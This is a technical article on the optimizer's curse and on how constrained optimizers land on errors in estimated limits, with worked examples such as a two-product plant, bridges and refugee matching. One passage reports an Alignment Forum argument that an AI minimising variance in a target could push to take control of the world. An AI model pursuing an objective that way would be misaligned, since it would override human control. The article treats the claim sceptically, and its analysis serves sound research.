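# The optimizer's curse and model error at the edge of the feasible set

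## Optimization under limits, and why the best solution usually lies on one

Mathematical optimization is the search for the choice that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible within a set of limits. Engineers use it to size beams and circuits, investors to divide money among assets, and aid agencies to put together food rations. The search usually relies on estimates of each choice's value and of the limits. Errors in the estimated values produce the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. Errors in the estimated limits cause a related problem, because the best solution tends to lie exactly on a limit. If the estimate of that limit is too generous, the solution will violate the true limit.

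The *objective* is the quantity to make as large or as small as possible. A *constraint* is a limit that a solution must respect, written h(x) ≤ 0, where x is the solution (one number, or a list of thousands). For example, a speed limit of 50 becomes speed − 50 ≤ 0. The value of h is negative when there is room to spare, zero at the limit, and positive when the limit is violated. *Convex Optimization*, a standard textbook by Boyd and Vandenberghe, puts every problem into this form and always minimizes, since maximizing a quantity is the same as minimizing its negative. The *feasible set* contains all solutions that respect every constraint. The *optimizer* is the software or person that chooses a solution.

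### A plant with two products

Suppose a small plant makes x tonnes of one product and y tonnes of another each day. It earns 3 thousand dollars on each tonne of the first and 2 thousand on each tonne of the second. The furnace can handle 4 tonnes a day in all. Buyers will take at most 3 tonnes of the first product. Nine units of raw material arrive each day, and a tonne of the first product uses 1 unit while a tonne of the second uses 3. The problem is then:

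maximize 3x + 2y
subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x + 3y ≤ 9, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

In the standard form, the furnace limit is x + y − 4 ≤ 0. On a graph, each limit is a straight line with a permitted side, and the lines enclose a polygon with five corners.

| Corner (x, y) | Limits met exactly | 3x + 2y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | buyers, y ≥ 0 | 9 |
| (3, 1) | furnace, buyers | 11 |
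| (1.5, 2.5) | furnace, raw material | 9.5 |
| (0, 3) | raw material, x ≥ 0 | 6 |

The best corner is (3, 1), worth 11. A constraint is an *active constraint* if the chosen solution meets it exactly, and a solution with at least one active constraint is a *boundary solution*. At (3, 1), the furnace and buyers' limits are active. The plan uses only 6 of the 9 units of raw material, so that limit is inactive.

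Checking the corners is enough because every point of the polygon is a weighted average of the corners, and a linear objective's value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at the corners. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so no point beats the best corner, though other points can tie with it. If both products earned 3, the corners (3, 1) and (1.5, 2.5) would both be worth 12, and so would every point on the edge between them.

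With two variables, a corner is a point where two limits meet, and with n variables, at least n limits must meet there. So a linear planning problem with a thousand variables and a bounded feasible set has an optimal solution at which at least a thousand constraints are active. Many of these will simply require a variable to be nonnegative (x ≥ 0), but there are plenty of chances for one of them to be a limit that somebody estimated badly.

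### The push outward

The corner argument needs straight lines, but solutions also tend toward the limits when the objective or constraints are curved. Boyd and Vandenberghe give a general test for a smooth objective, which is that at an optimal point, no small step toward another feasible point has a slope that improves the objective. Strictly inside the feasible set, small steps in every direction are permitted, so a point there can be optimal only if the slope is zero in every direction. Otherwise, some small step improves the objective, and the improvement continues until the slope vanishes or a limit blocks every direction that would still help.

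When the objective is curved, the best feasible plan can lie partway along an edge. Suppose the goal is to come as close as possible to an order for 3 tonnes of each product, measured by straight-line distance on the graph. The plan (3, 3) is infeasible, and the closest feasible plan is (2, 2), which lies between the ends of the furnace edge, so only the furnace constraint is active.

*Fundamentals of Optimization* (Rockafellar, 2007) gives the example of a manufacturer who wants to proportion a cylindrical can of a given volume so that the material for twelve cans and their box costs as little as possible. The manufacturer can require exactly that volume or at least that volume, and the answer is the same, because a larger can costs more and minimizing the cost shrinks the can to the required volume.

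The box in that example also has a maximum size, which may or may not matter. Rockafellar notes that when a problem has many variables and constraints, there is little hope of working out beforehand which constraints will be active. This complicates algorithm design. It also makes it hard to decide which limits to measure carefully and which to guess, since one often learns which limits are important only by solving the problem.

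Russell (2014) observed in *Of myths and moonshine* that when the objective depends on only some of the variables, optimization will often also push the remaining unconstrained ones to extreme values, including ones that people care about. The plant shows how this can happen even with simple limits. Let z be furnace capacity that the operators leave idle so that the furnace can cool. The furnace limit becomes x + y + z ≤ 4, with z ≥ 0. The objective doesn't include z, and any plan with z above zero gives up capacity that could go to the second product, so the optimal plan has no cooling time.

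### When the limit is itself an estimate

So far the plant's owner has known every limit, but in practice people often have only data. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from two such cases. A doctor wants a chemotherapy regimen with a cap on toxicity, and has records of past treatments and their effects but no formula that connects them. A food-aid planner wants a cheap, nutritious basket that people will be willing to eat. For the second case, a simplified version of a World Food Programme problem, the researchers used 121,589 simulated baskets, each with a palatability score between 0 and 1, to train models that predict the score from a basket's contents. They then required the predicted score to be at least 0.5.

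Such a stand-in is a *constraint model*, or surrogate, written ĥ(x). The optimizer uses ĥ(x) ≤ 0 in place of h(x) ≤ 0, and the solutions that satisfy it form the *modelled feasible set*. The model's error at x is h(x) − ĥ(x). A positive value is a *lenient error*, in which the model rates the solution safer than it is. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, call such an error optimistic and the opposite one pessimistic. A model that is too strict excludes good solutions, while one that is too lenient can admit solutions that break the true limit.

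Whether a lenient error does any harm depends on how much room the solution has left. The true constraint value is the modelled value plus the error:

h(x) = ĥ(x) + [h(x) − ĥ(x)]

A solution well inside the modelled feasible set has ĥ(x) far below zero, so it still satisfies the true constraint if the model underestimates h(x) by no more than that margin. On the modelled limit, ĥ(x) is zero and h(x) equals the model's error, so the solution violates the true constraint if the model underestimates h(x) at all. Solutions on the modelled limit are common. In one experiment by Thind and colleagues, the learned constraint was active at 64% of the solutions for a simulated methane reactor and 70% of those for a simulated chemical plant.

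Suppose the furnace at the two-product plant can handle 4 tonnes, but the owner's model puts the limit at 4.1, so it is too lenient by 0.1 tonnes everywhere. The optimal plan moves from (3, 1) to (3, 1.1), and its apparent value rises from 11 to 11.2. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) distinguishes between the damage such a model can do to the optimal value, to the solution, and to feasibility. Here the value is off by 0.2, the plan is off by 0.1 tonnes, and the furnace is overloaded by 0.1 tonnes.

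The mistake adds a thin strip along the furnace edge of the modelled feasible set, about 2% of the set's total area. A plan picked at random from the set would fall in the strip only about one time in fifty, but the optimal plan lies in it.

### What leniency is worth

Optimization theory has a tool for predicting the 0.2. Each constraint has a *multiplier*, a nonnegative number that measures how strongly the constraint restricts the objective. At a corner like (3, 1), the objective is a weighted sum of the quantities that the active limits cap, and the multipliers are the weights. Here 3x + 2y = 2 · (x + y) + 1 · x, so the furnace limit has multiplier 2, the buyers' limit has multiplier 1, and every other limit has multiplier 0.

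The same weights prove that 11 is the best possible value. For any feasible plan,

3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + 1·x ≤ 2·4 + 1·3 = 11

If 4.1 replaces 4, the right-hand side becomes 11.2. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove the general result that, under suitable conditions, the multiplier is the rate at which the optimal value improves as the limit loosens. They also show that a constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero, a property called complementary slackness. If the owner's model overstated the supply of raw material by one unit, the plan wouldn't change.

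Economists and planners usually read a multiplier as a price. Lecture notes from Stanford introduce it as the amount one should be willing to pay for a little more of a scarce resource, such as plant capacity. For the furnace, that amount is $2,000 per tonne of daily capacity. If the model sets a limit too loosely, the extra capacity isn't real, and the multiplier measures how much the optimizer gains on paper per unit of error. A small error of this kind therefore looks very profitable when the limit has a large multiplier.

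The shadow price holds only over a certain range. Vella (2021) covers these ranges in *Sensitivity Analysis and Duality*, along with shadow prices, which he also calls marginal values. The furnace's shadow price of 2 holds while its capacity is between 3 and 5 tonnes. Above 5, the raw material runs out first, and more furnace capacity adds nothing. Where the theory applies, the multiplier gives an upper bound on the gain from a looser limit, and the actual gain from a large error in the limit can be much smaller.

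A large error can also make the misestimated limit inactive. If the model puts the furnace capacity at 6 tonnes, the optimal plan becomes (3, 2), with an apparent value of 13, and the active limits are those set by the buyers and the raw material. This plan leaves a tonne of furnace capacity unused in the model but exceeds the real capacity by a tonne. Someone who double-checked only the active constraints would never look at the furnace.

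Errors that make the limit too strict are different. If the model sets the limit at 3.9, the plan becomes (3, 0.9), worth 10.8, so the plant loses 0.2 but the furnace is fine.

### When the best solution lies inside

There are two main ways for a solution to stop short of the limits. In one, the objective has its peak inside the feasible set. If the order is for 1 tonne of each product, and the plant wants to match it as closely as possible, the best plan is (1, 1). The objective is flat at that point, every multiplier is zero, and leniency gains nothing. The furnace could have a true capacity of as little as 2 tonnes, half of what the model says, and the plan would still be safe. (If the order were for 2 tonnes of each, the peak would lie exactly on the furnace limit. The constraint would be active with a multiplier of zero, so a more lenient model wouldn't tempt the plan any further.)

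A peak in one quantity doesn't remove the pressure on everything else, though. A post on the Alignment Forum, *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, takes up Russell's remark and asks whether it still applies when the objective aims at an ordinary value. Its example is an AI system that should keep widget production v at 15, with the objective −(v − 15)². If production fluctuates at random, the expected value of this objective is

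−variance of v − (average of v − 15)²

The average can stay at 15, but less variance is always better, so the objective rewards anything that drives the variance toward zero, such as excess capacity or tighter control of suppliers. The post argues that this could lead a powerful system to take control of the world. That conclusion goes well beyond the algebra, because it depends on what the system can do and what it would take to remove the remaining variance. Still, optimizing an objective with a peak can push hard against limits on the things that affect how precisely the system hits the peak.

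The other way is to add a penalty that grows as the solution approaches the limit. A common choice is the logarithm of the remaining room, which falls without bound as the room goes to zero. Take a single variable x with the limit x ≤ 4, and maximize x + w·log(4 − x), where w sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is 1 − w/(4 − x), which is zero at x = 4 − w. The solution is 3 with w = 1 and 3.9 with w = 0.1, and it stays below the limit for any positive w. But the penalty is based on the modelled limit. If the model puts the limit at 4.5 when the true limit is 4, the solution with w = 0.1 is 4.4, which is inside the modelled feasible set but outside the true one. Thind and colleagues used a different penalty in one of their tests, which pulled solutions toward a fixed point that satisfied the true constraint.

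A penalty that begins only at the limit doesn't have this effect. Rockafellar suggests one for a warehouse, where the owner is charged for inventory above capacity as if renting extra space. In the two-product plant, an extra tonne of furnace load brings in 2. A charge above 2 for each tonne of overload therefore leaves the plan at the limit, while a lower charge makes overloading worthwhile.

Most practical problems that minimize cost or maximize output have no optimum inside the feasible set, so their solutions lie on a limit. A constraint model could still be as accurate there as anywhere else, or even more accurate if the measurements were taken near the limit. But a solution on the limit has no margin for error, whatever the size of the error. Maragno and colleagues warn that the error may also be larger there, because optimal solutions are often at the extremes of the feasible region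 and predictive models generally lose accuracy away from their data. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) gives a stronger warning that small errors in a learned constraint can be "systematically exploited during the optimization", which would mean that solutions don't land on these errors only by chance. When does the objective drive an optimizer to where its model is least reliable?

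## How choosing the highest estimate selects error

Even in a problem with no constraints, an optimizer tends to select overestimated options because it compares estimates rather than true values. Suppose a company is considering three projects, all worth exactly zero, and its analysts estimate each one with an independent error that is as likely to be positive as negative. The company picks the project with the highest estimate. All three estimates fall below zero one time in eight, so seven times in eight the company picks a project that looks profitable but isn't.

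Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and proved that it is general. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each alternative open to a client and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They define an alternative's true value as the expected value the analysts would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. A $50,000 study gives only an estimate of this value, and calculating it exactly might cost millions. Over many decisions, the luck that makes some good choices turn out badly averages out, but the error from picking the highest estimate does not.

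### The theorem

Call the true values μ₁, …, μₙ and the estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. An estimate is *unbiased* if it would equal the true value on average over many repetitions of the study. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option with the highest true value. The disappointment is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, and it splits into three parts:

V_k − μ_k = (V_k − V_m) + (V_m − μ_m) + (μ_m − μ_k)

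The first part is never negative, because k has the highest estimate. The third is never negative either, because m has the highest true value. The middle part is the error in the estimate of one particular option, which the true values single out whatever the estimates turn out to be, so it averages zero. The expected disappointment is therefore at least zero:

E[V_k] ≥ E[μ_k]

This holds only if the errors average zero, but they don't have to be normal, independent or equal in size. If analysts underestimate every option by a wide enough margin, the one they choose will, on average, turn out better than they estimated.

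The inequality is strict if there is any chance that another option's estimate is higher than the best option's, or that a tie leads to a worse option. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an online essay, gives a similar proof and restates the condition as whether the estimates can lead to a wrong choice. If they can, the average surprise is unpleasant.

The third part is the true value lost by choosing k instead of m, while the first is only an error in the forecast. In the company's case, all three projects are worth the same, so the choice loses no value and the whole disappointment is a forecasting error. If the estimate is a proxy for the real goal, the effect is also called regressional Goodhart.

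### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler give an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three options of equal true value with independent normal errors. It is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the distribution from which these numbers follow. If F(v) is the chance that a single error is below v, the chance that all n errors are below v is F(v)ⁿ. With ten options, this chance is one half when v is 1.5 standard deviations, so the winning estimate is too high by more than that half the time.

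The growth slows as options are added. Thirty options give about 2 standard deviations, a hundred give about 2.5, and a thousand give only about 3.2. Analysts will gain more by halving their errors, if they can, than by cutting a list of a hundred options to ten.

Options usually differ in true value, which weakens the effect. Smith and Winkler considered three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, where Δ is the separation in standard deviations of the error. As Δ grows, the best option wins more often, and if it always won, the disappointment would vanish. But the numbers in their paper were wrong. After Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the error, Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction, from which these rows come:

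| Separation Δ | Disappointment printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1.0, the true disappointment is more than twice the originally printed figure, and at 2.0 it is about four times as large. Readers who relied on the original figures would have concluded that moderate differences between options nearly remove the problem. Those figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

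Smith and Winkler attributed the mistake to their simulation model but didn't say what was wrong with it. The printed figures closely match the first part of the disappointment in the proof above, so the simulation may have compared the winning estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the true value of the chosen one. In that case, the gap between the two columns is the third part, the value lost through wrong choices. At a separation of 1.0, that loss would be 0.32 standard deviations, more than the forecasting error of 0.22.

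### Shared errors and unequal errors

Estimates of different options often share ingredients. Smith and Winkler mention plans for developing an oil field, which all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there. This sharing can affect the average disappointment. Suppose two options have equal true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen estimate is too high by half a unit on average. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. If the errors are always opposite, the optimizer always picks the estimate that is too high, and the disappointment is always one unit.

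If the errors are normal and equal in size, and every pair has correlation ρ, the expected disappointment is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With three options and a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 0.85 to 0.60. But correlation doesn't make the estimates more accurate. If the geologists overestimate the oil, every plan for the field will fall short of its estimate, but that error doesn't affect which plan is chosen.

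Errors of unequal size cause more trouble because they can change which option is chosen. Suppose twenty options have equal true value, ten with careful estimates (standard deviation 1) and ten with rough ones (standard deviation 3). On average, the highest careful estimate will be 1.54 too high and the highest rough estimate 4.62 too high, so the chosen option will usually be one with a rough estimate.

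A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which picking the highest estimate leads to a worse choice. There are ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with the number of coins plus a random error. One label has no error and reads 50. The errors on the other nine are each the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and those labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Each of these nine boxes holds 45 coins. Someone who picks the box labeled 60 gets 15 coins fewer than the label stated and 5 fewer than the box labeled 50 would have given.

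An employer who hires everyone above a certain test score can also select for error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a review of bias and noise in decisions, notes that such a cutoff admits too many people from a group with noisier scores, and that the people it admits from that group are worse.

### Oil leases and other precursors

Parts of the result had already appeared in three works that *The Optimizer's Curse* cites. In *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971), Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield, argued that the winner of an auction for a drilling lease tends to be the company that most overestimated the oil, an effect known as the *winner's curse*. In the auction, many bidders estimate the value of one tract and the highest bid wins, whereas in the optimizer's curse one decision-maker estimates the values of many options.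 Since the tract is worth roughly the same to every bidder, an auction resembles the case of zero separation.

According to *Decision System Engineering*, the winning bids in the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope totaled $900 million, and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. This gap means the bidders disagreed widely, but it doesn't prove that the winners overpaid. Classroom experiments are clearer because the experimenter knows the true value. In auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three or four bidders earned part of the profit that theory predicted, while groups of six or seven lost money. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) found that the winner's curse grows with the number of bidders and with their uncertainty about the prize. These two factors correspond to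 the number of options and the size of the errors in Smith and Winkler's calculation. Auctions also involve strategy, since bidders who understand the curse can bid less.

*A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates for Capital Investment Projects* (Brown, 1974) applied the idea to a single firm. If a firm accepts the projects with the highest estimated revenue, those projects will earn less than estimated on average, even if its estimates of all proposed projects are unbiased. *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (Harrison and March, 1984) studied the gap between expectation and outcome in organizations, and Smith and Winkler adopted its term "postdecision surprise".

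### Choosing from a continuous range

The theorem above covers choosing from a list of options, but many optimizers choose a number or a vector of numbers. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, study an optimizer that picks the decision that would have done best on n past observations. They minimize rather than maximize, so their inequalities are reversed.

Let F(x) be the true expected value of decision x, let F̂(x) be its average value over the observations, and let x̂ be the decision with the highest F̂. For any decision fixed in advance, F̂(x) is an unbiased estimate of F(x). Then

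E[F̂(x̂)] = E[max F̂(x)] ≥ max F(x) ≥ E[F(x̂)]

The first inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average of its inputs. The maximum of a set of numbers is a convex function of them. The second holds because no decision has a higher true value than the best one.

A bet on a fair coin is a simple example. The decision x is a stake between −1 and 1, where a negative stake is a bet on tails. The bettor wins x on heads and loses x on tails, so every stake has a true expected value of zero. Suppose the bettor looks at four past tosses and chooses the stake that would have earned the most. If the tosses split evenly (probability 3/8), no stake looks profitable. If they split three to one (probability 1/2), the best stake seems to earn 0.5 per toss, and if they all agree (probability 1/8), it seems to earn 1. On average,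 the bettor overestimates the value of the chosen stake by 0.375 per toss. With a hundred past tosses, the average overestimate falls to about 0.08. Unless the tosses split evenly, the best-looking stake is always 1 or −1, at the edge of the allowed range.

The disappointment is modest here, even with infinitely many stakes to choose from, because all the estimates depend on one number, the share of heads, and their errors move together. The size of the disappointment depends on how many independent ways the estimates can go wrong, so problems with many variables and little data are the most exposed.

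The disappointment also depends on the shape of the objective. If each bet also carries a cost of x²/2, the objective has a peak, and the best-looking stake is usually small. With a hundred tosses, the expected disappointment drops to 0.01, because on average the bettor expects to earn 0.005 and loses 0.005. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the version without the cost, because an exactly fair coin is the worst case for that version. With a clearly biased coin, a bettor without the cost would nearly always bet on the right side and have almost no disappointment.

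Iyengar and colleagues use calculus to estimate the bias and subtract it. They tested their correction on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, to decide how cautious the optimizer should be about errors in the data. The plain average over the data made the portfolios look better than they were. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses a portfolio using four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, made them look worse than they were because it chose each portfolio using less data. The corrected estimate was accurate enough to identify the best level of caution.

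### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analysts knew beforehand. They describe the likely true values of options of this kind by a *prior* distribution and then use Bayes' rule to update it with the estimate. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the result is a weighted average:

adjusted value = prior mean + w · (estimate − prior mean)

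w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

*Shrinkage* moves an estimate back toward the prior mean, from hardly at all if the estimate is precise (w close to 1) to most of the way if it is noisy (small w).

Suppose the true values of past projects averaged 5, with a variance of 4. One new project has an estimate of 10 with a noise variance of 9, and another has an estimate of 8 with a noise variance of 1.

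| | Estimate | Noise variance | w | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First project | 10 | 9 | 4/13 ≈ 0.31 | 6.5 |
| Second project | 8 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 7.4 |

The ranking reverses, but under these assumptions the first project still has about a one-in-three chance of being the better one.

If the prior and the noise model are right, choosing the highest adjusted value causes no expected disappointment. Let Mᵢ be the adjusted value of option i, which is the average of μᵢ over everything that the estimates V leave uncertain, and let k now be the option with the highest M. Once the estimates are in, k and M_k are fixed numbers, so

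E[μ_k − M_k | V] = E[μ_k | V] − M_k = M_k − M_k = 0

This is true for every set of estimates, so it is also true on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that choosing k is at least as good on average as choosing j, the option with the highest raw estimate. The expected advantage of k over j is E[M_k − M_j], which can't be negative because k has the highest M.

One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the adjusted values are also estimates, so picking the highest should bring the problem back. It doesn't, because raw and adjusted estimates are unbiased in different senses. A raw estimate is right on average over all the studies that could have been done on an option with a given true value. But the decision-maker has only one set of estimates and doesn't know the true values. An adjusted value is right on average over all the true values that could have produced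 those estimates, so using the estimates to choose an option doesn't bias it.

If all the options have the same prior and the same noise variance, shrinkage lowers the high estimates without changing their order. The naive choice is still the best available, and only the forecast needs correcting. Gelman (July 2026) emphasizes this case in *The optimizer's curse*. He says the optimizer may be making perfectly good decisions even though a naive estimate of their value is too optimistic. His post discusses a decision tree in which chance determines a situation and the decision-maker then chooses between two actions. If both actions are equally good in every situation and the errors are independent and normal, the chosen action looks 0.56 standard deviations too good on average. Averaging over a thousand situations doesn't remove this bias, because it has the same direction in each one. But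 Gelman's description doesn't fit options with unequal noise, where naive decisions can also be bad, as with the two projects.

### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking, "where do you get these pdf's?" (A pdf is a probability density function, here the prior and the noise distribution.) In the example of the two projects, the ranking depends heavily on the prior. With a prior variance of 16 instead of 4, the adjusted values are 8.2 and 7.8, and the first project wins again. The ranking switches at a prior variance of 11. If the variance stays at 4, the ranking switches when the prior mean exceeds 6.75. Two analysts who agree on every estimate and noise variance could therefore recommend different projects because their priors differ.

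A very wide prior doesn't solve this, because it leaves the estimates almost unchanged, even though the proof still implies zero disappointment. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that if true values really were so spread out, their separation would mean that the estimates seldom led to a wrong choice. If the true values are in fact close together, the prior is wrong and the proof no longer applies. According to the essay, this is probably the usual situation, since people who don't know much tend to choose priors that are wider than the true spread, and so correct too little.

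One reply is to learn the prior from the estimates themselves. When errors are independent of true values, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus that of the noise. If several hundred estimates have a variance of 13 and the noise variance is 9, the true values must have a variance of about 4. Smith and Winkler proposed a hierarchical model that shrinks each estimate toward a mix of the prior mean and the average of all the estimates. Gelman, Rogard and Lu independently proposed hierarchical models for decision trees in 2007, along with a correction based on simulated data. Learning the prior this way works well for a company that runs hundreds of similar experiments, but it does little for someone with three very different options, and it still requires knowing the noise variance.

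Even large companies can get the prior wrong. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues work at Meta, where the same online experiments often serve both to pick a change and to measure its effect. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), they warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection, and propose a method that adjusts the strength of shrinkage for each experiment. In simulations in the 2026 version of the paper, ordinary shrinkage was best when its prior was right or only slightly off. As the true average effect moved away from the assumed one, ordinary shrinkage got worse, while the unadjusted estimates improved because the effects had become large compared with the noise. The hybrid method lost much less accuracy than ordinary shrinkage under a wrong prior and beat the unadjusted estimates throughout.

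Another remedy doesn't need a prior. If each option has two independent, unbiased estimates, the optimizer can choose with the first and forecast with the second. The second estimate had no part in the choice, so its error still averages zero for the chosen option. In practice, this could mean running a new study of the chosen option alone. However, data held back for the forecast can't improve the choice, and the method doesn't stop noisy options from winning. Reinforcement learning uses the same method. Q-learning algorithms use one set of estimates both to pick the best next action and to value it, which inflates the values. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets, using one to pick the action and the other to value it.

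### Errors that a second sample repeats

Splitting the data removes only the errors that differ between the two halves. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how much error can remain. They study rules that assign people to treatments, prices or places. Past data contain each person's outcome only under the assignment that person received, so analysts often train a model to predict the outcomes of the other assignments, then use it both to find the best rule and to forecast its benefit.

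Bastani and colleagues looked for this practice in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. Among 55 papers that estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported a gain, 53 forecast the gain with a model, and 35 of those 53 used the same model that had produced the decision. Many papers gave no justification. Those that did mostly argued that the model was accurate or stable, and four trained a separate model on held-out data.

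Two examples show why these defences can fail. In the first, a treatment can have any strength t from 0 to 1. Its benefit rises steadily to a maximum of 1 at t = 0.99, then falls to 0 at t = 1. Analysts with unlimited data, spread evenly over all strengths, fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is 0.995, and its typical error is only about 6% of the maximum benefit. But the optimizer chooses t = 1, where the line predicts a benefit of 0.995 and the true benefit is 0. A second sample would produce the same line and the same forecast.

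Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the plunge is artificial, but they argue that it represents a common problem. When there are many variables, a simple model is too high in many small regions. Smith and Winkler's theorem doesn't cover this example because the estimates are biased. The optimizer still selects overestimates, but they come from the shape of the model instead of random noise.

In the second example, the model can fit the truth. Refugees can go to town A or town B, and each person's outcome depends only on a personal trait x, which averages zero, and not on the town. Almost everyone in the data went to B, so the data can barely distinguish an effect of x in general from an effect of x that exists only in B. The analysts use ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, and it splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model therefore predicts that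 people with a low x will suffer only half as much from it in A. The optimizer sends them all there and forecasts an average gain of about 0.2 times the size of the effect, when the real gain is zero. A fresh sample leads to the same split. Enough data would correct the model if the share of people in the data who went to A stayed fixed, so the error persists only if that share keeps shrinking as the data grow.

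The largest test is a simulation of refugee resettlement in the United States. Bansak and colleagues (2018) and Ahani and colleagues (2021) had proposed algorithms that place refugees where a model predicts the best chance of employment, and had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues simulated 43 locations and 33,000 past placements. Each person's chance of a job was half a personal effect and half a location effect, with no interaction, so when every location was full, no reassignment could change the expected employment rate. The 2018 method still produced an estimated gain of around 60%. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains. Retraining the models on resampled data, as Ahani and colleagues had done, removed most of the bias for one type of model, part of it for another and none for the third.

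*Inverse probability weighting* is an unbiased alternative that needs no model of the outcomes. It counts only people whose actual placement matches the proposed one, and gives more weight to unlikely matches. But with 43 locations there are few matches, and in the simulation the results were too noisy to be of much use. Bastani and colleagues consider this intermediate amount of data the most dangerous, because it is enough to train a convincing model but too little to check it.

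They say that the simulation doesn't prove the real algorithms ineffective. They sent their critique to both teams before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by re-estimating the gains with inverse probability weighting and related methods. The gains stayed about the same size and were statistically significant in most cases. So the original forecast may have been roughly right, even though the method behind it could have produced a similar estimate where no gain existed. In these simulations, the optimizer was given the true number of refugees each location could take. If a model has to estimate those limits too, the optimizer can also select errors in the constraints.

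## How an optimizer finds the points where its constraint model is too lenient

A haulage firm wants to send the heaviest truck it can over a bridge that can carry 40 tonnes. The firm has only an engineer's estimate of the limit, Ĉ, which is as likely to be too high as too low. The true constraint on the load x is h(x) = x − 40 ≤ 0, and the constraint model is ĥ(x) = x − Ĉ ≤ 0. If the firm loads the truck to the estimated limit, x = Ĉ and h(x) = Ĉ − 40, which is the engineer's error. The truck is too heavy half the time. If the errors average zero, so does the overshoot (counting underloads as negative), because the firm has only one estimate and so cannot select one that is too high.

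Now give the firm k routes, each with its own bridge. Every bridge can carry 40 tonnes, and the engineer's errors are independent. The firm takes the route with the highest estimated limit and loads the truck to that limit. The bridge is safe only if all k estimates are too low, which has probability 2^(−k), so

P(overload) = 1 − 2^(−k)

With three routes, this is 87.5%. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes, the truck is 1.7 tonnes too heavy on average. That is 0.85 standard deviations, the same as the average disappointment from choosing among three equally good projects. A company that picks an overestimated project gets less than it expected, but a haulage firm that picks an overestimated bridge still carries the load it planned, and that load exceeds the bridge's true limit.

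Suppose the firm adds a margin by subtracting 1.28 standard deviations from each estimate, which is enough to make 90% of bridges safe. The truck is safe less than 90% of the time, because the firm doesn't pick its bridge at random. With three routes, the truck is safe only if all three errors are below the margin, which happens 73% of the time (0.9³). With ten routes, it happens 35% of the time.

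The effect is weaker if the routes' true limits differ. When the limits of two routes are one standard deviation apart, the chance of an overload is 68% instead of 75%, and it approaches 50% as the gap widens. Shared errors also weaken the effect. If the engineer uses the same load tables for every bridge, so that the errors have a correlation of 0.5, three routes give a 75% chance of an overload.

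### Limits that must all hold

The 87.5% figure can also arise without selection. Suppose the firm sends three trucks, one by each route, and loads each to its estimated limit. At least one truck is too heavy 87.5% of the time, but each truck is too heavy only half the time, and the average error is still zero.

A plan with several active constraints is in this position. At the best corner of the two-product plant, the furnace and buyers' limits are both active. If both limits were estimated independently, with small symmetric errors, the plan would break at least one of them 75% of the time. With ten such limits, it would break at least one 99.9% of the time. So an inspector who finds that nearly every optimized plan breaks some limit can't conclude that the optimizer favours lenient errors. Finding that the errors at the active limits are lenient on average would be better evidence.

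Three bridges in a row on one road have the opposite effect, because the optimizer usually selects an estimate that is too strict. The truck has to cross all three, so the firm loads it to the lowest of the three estimates. The truck is too heavy only if all three estimates are too high, which happens one time in eight. On average, it carries 0.85 standard deviations less than it could.

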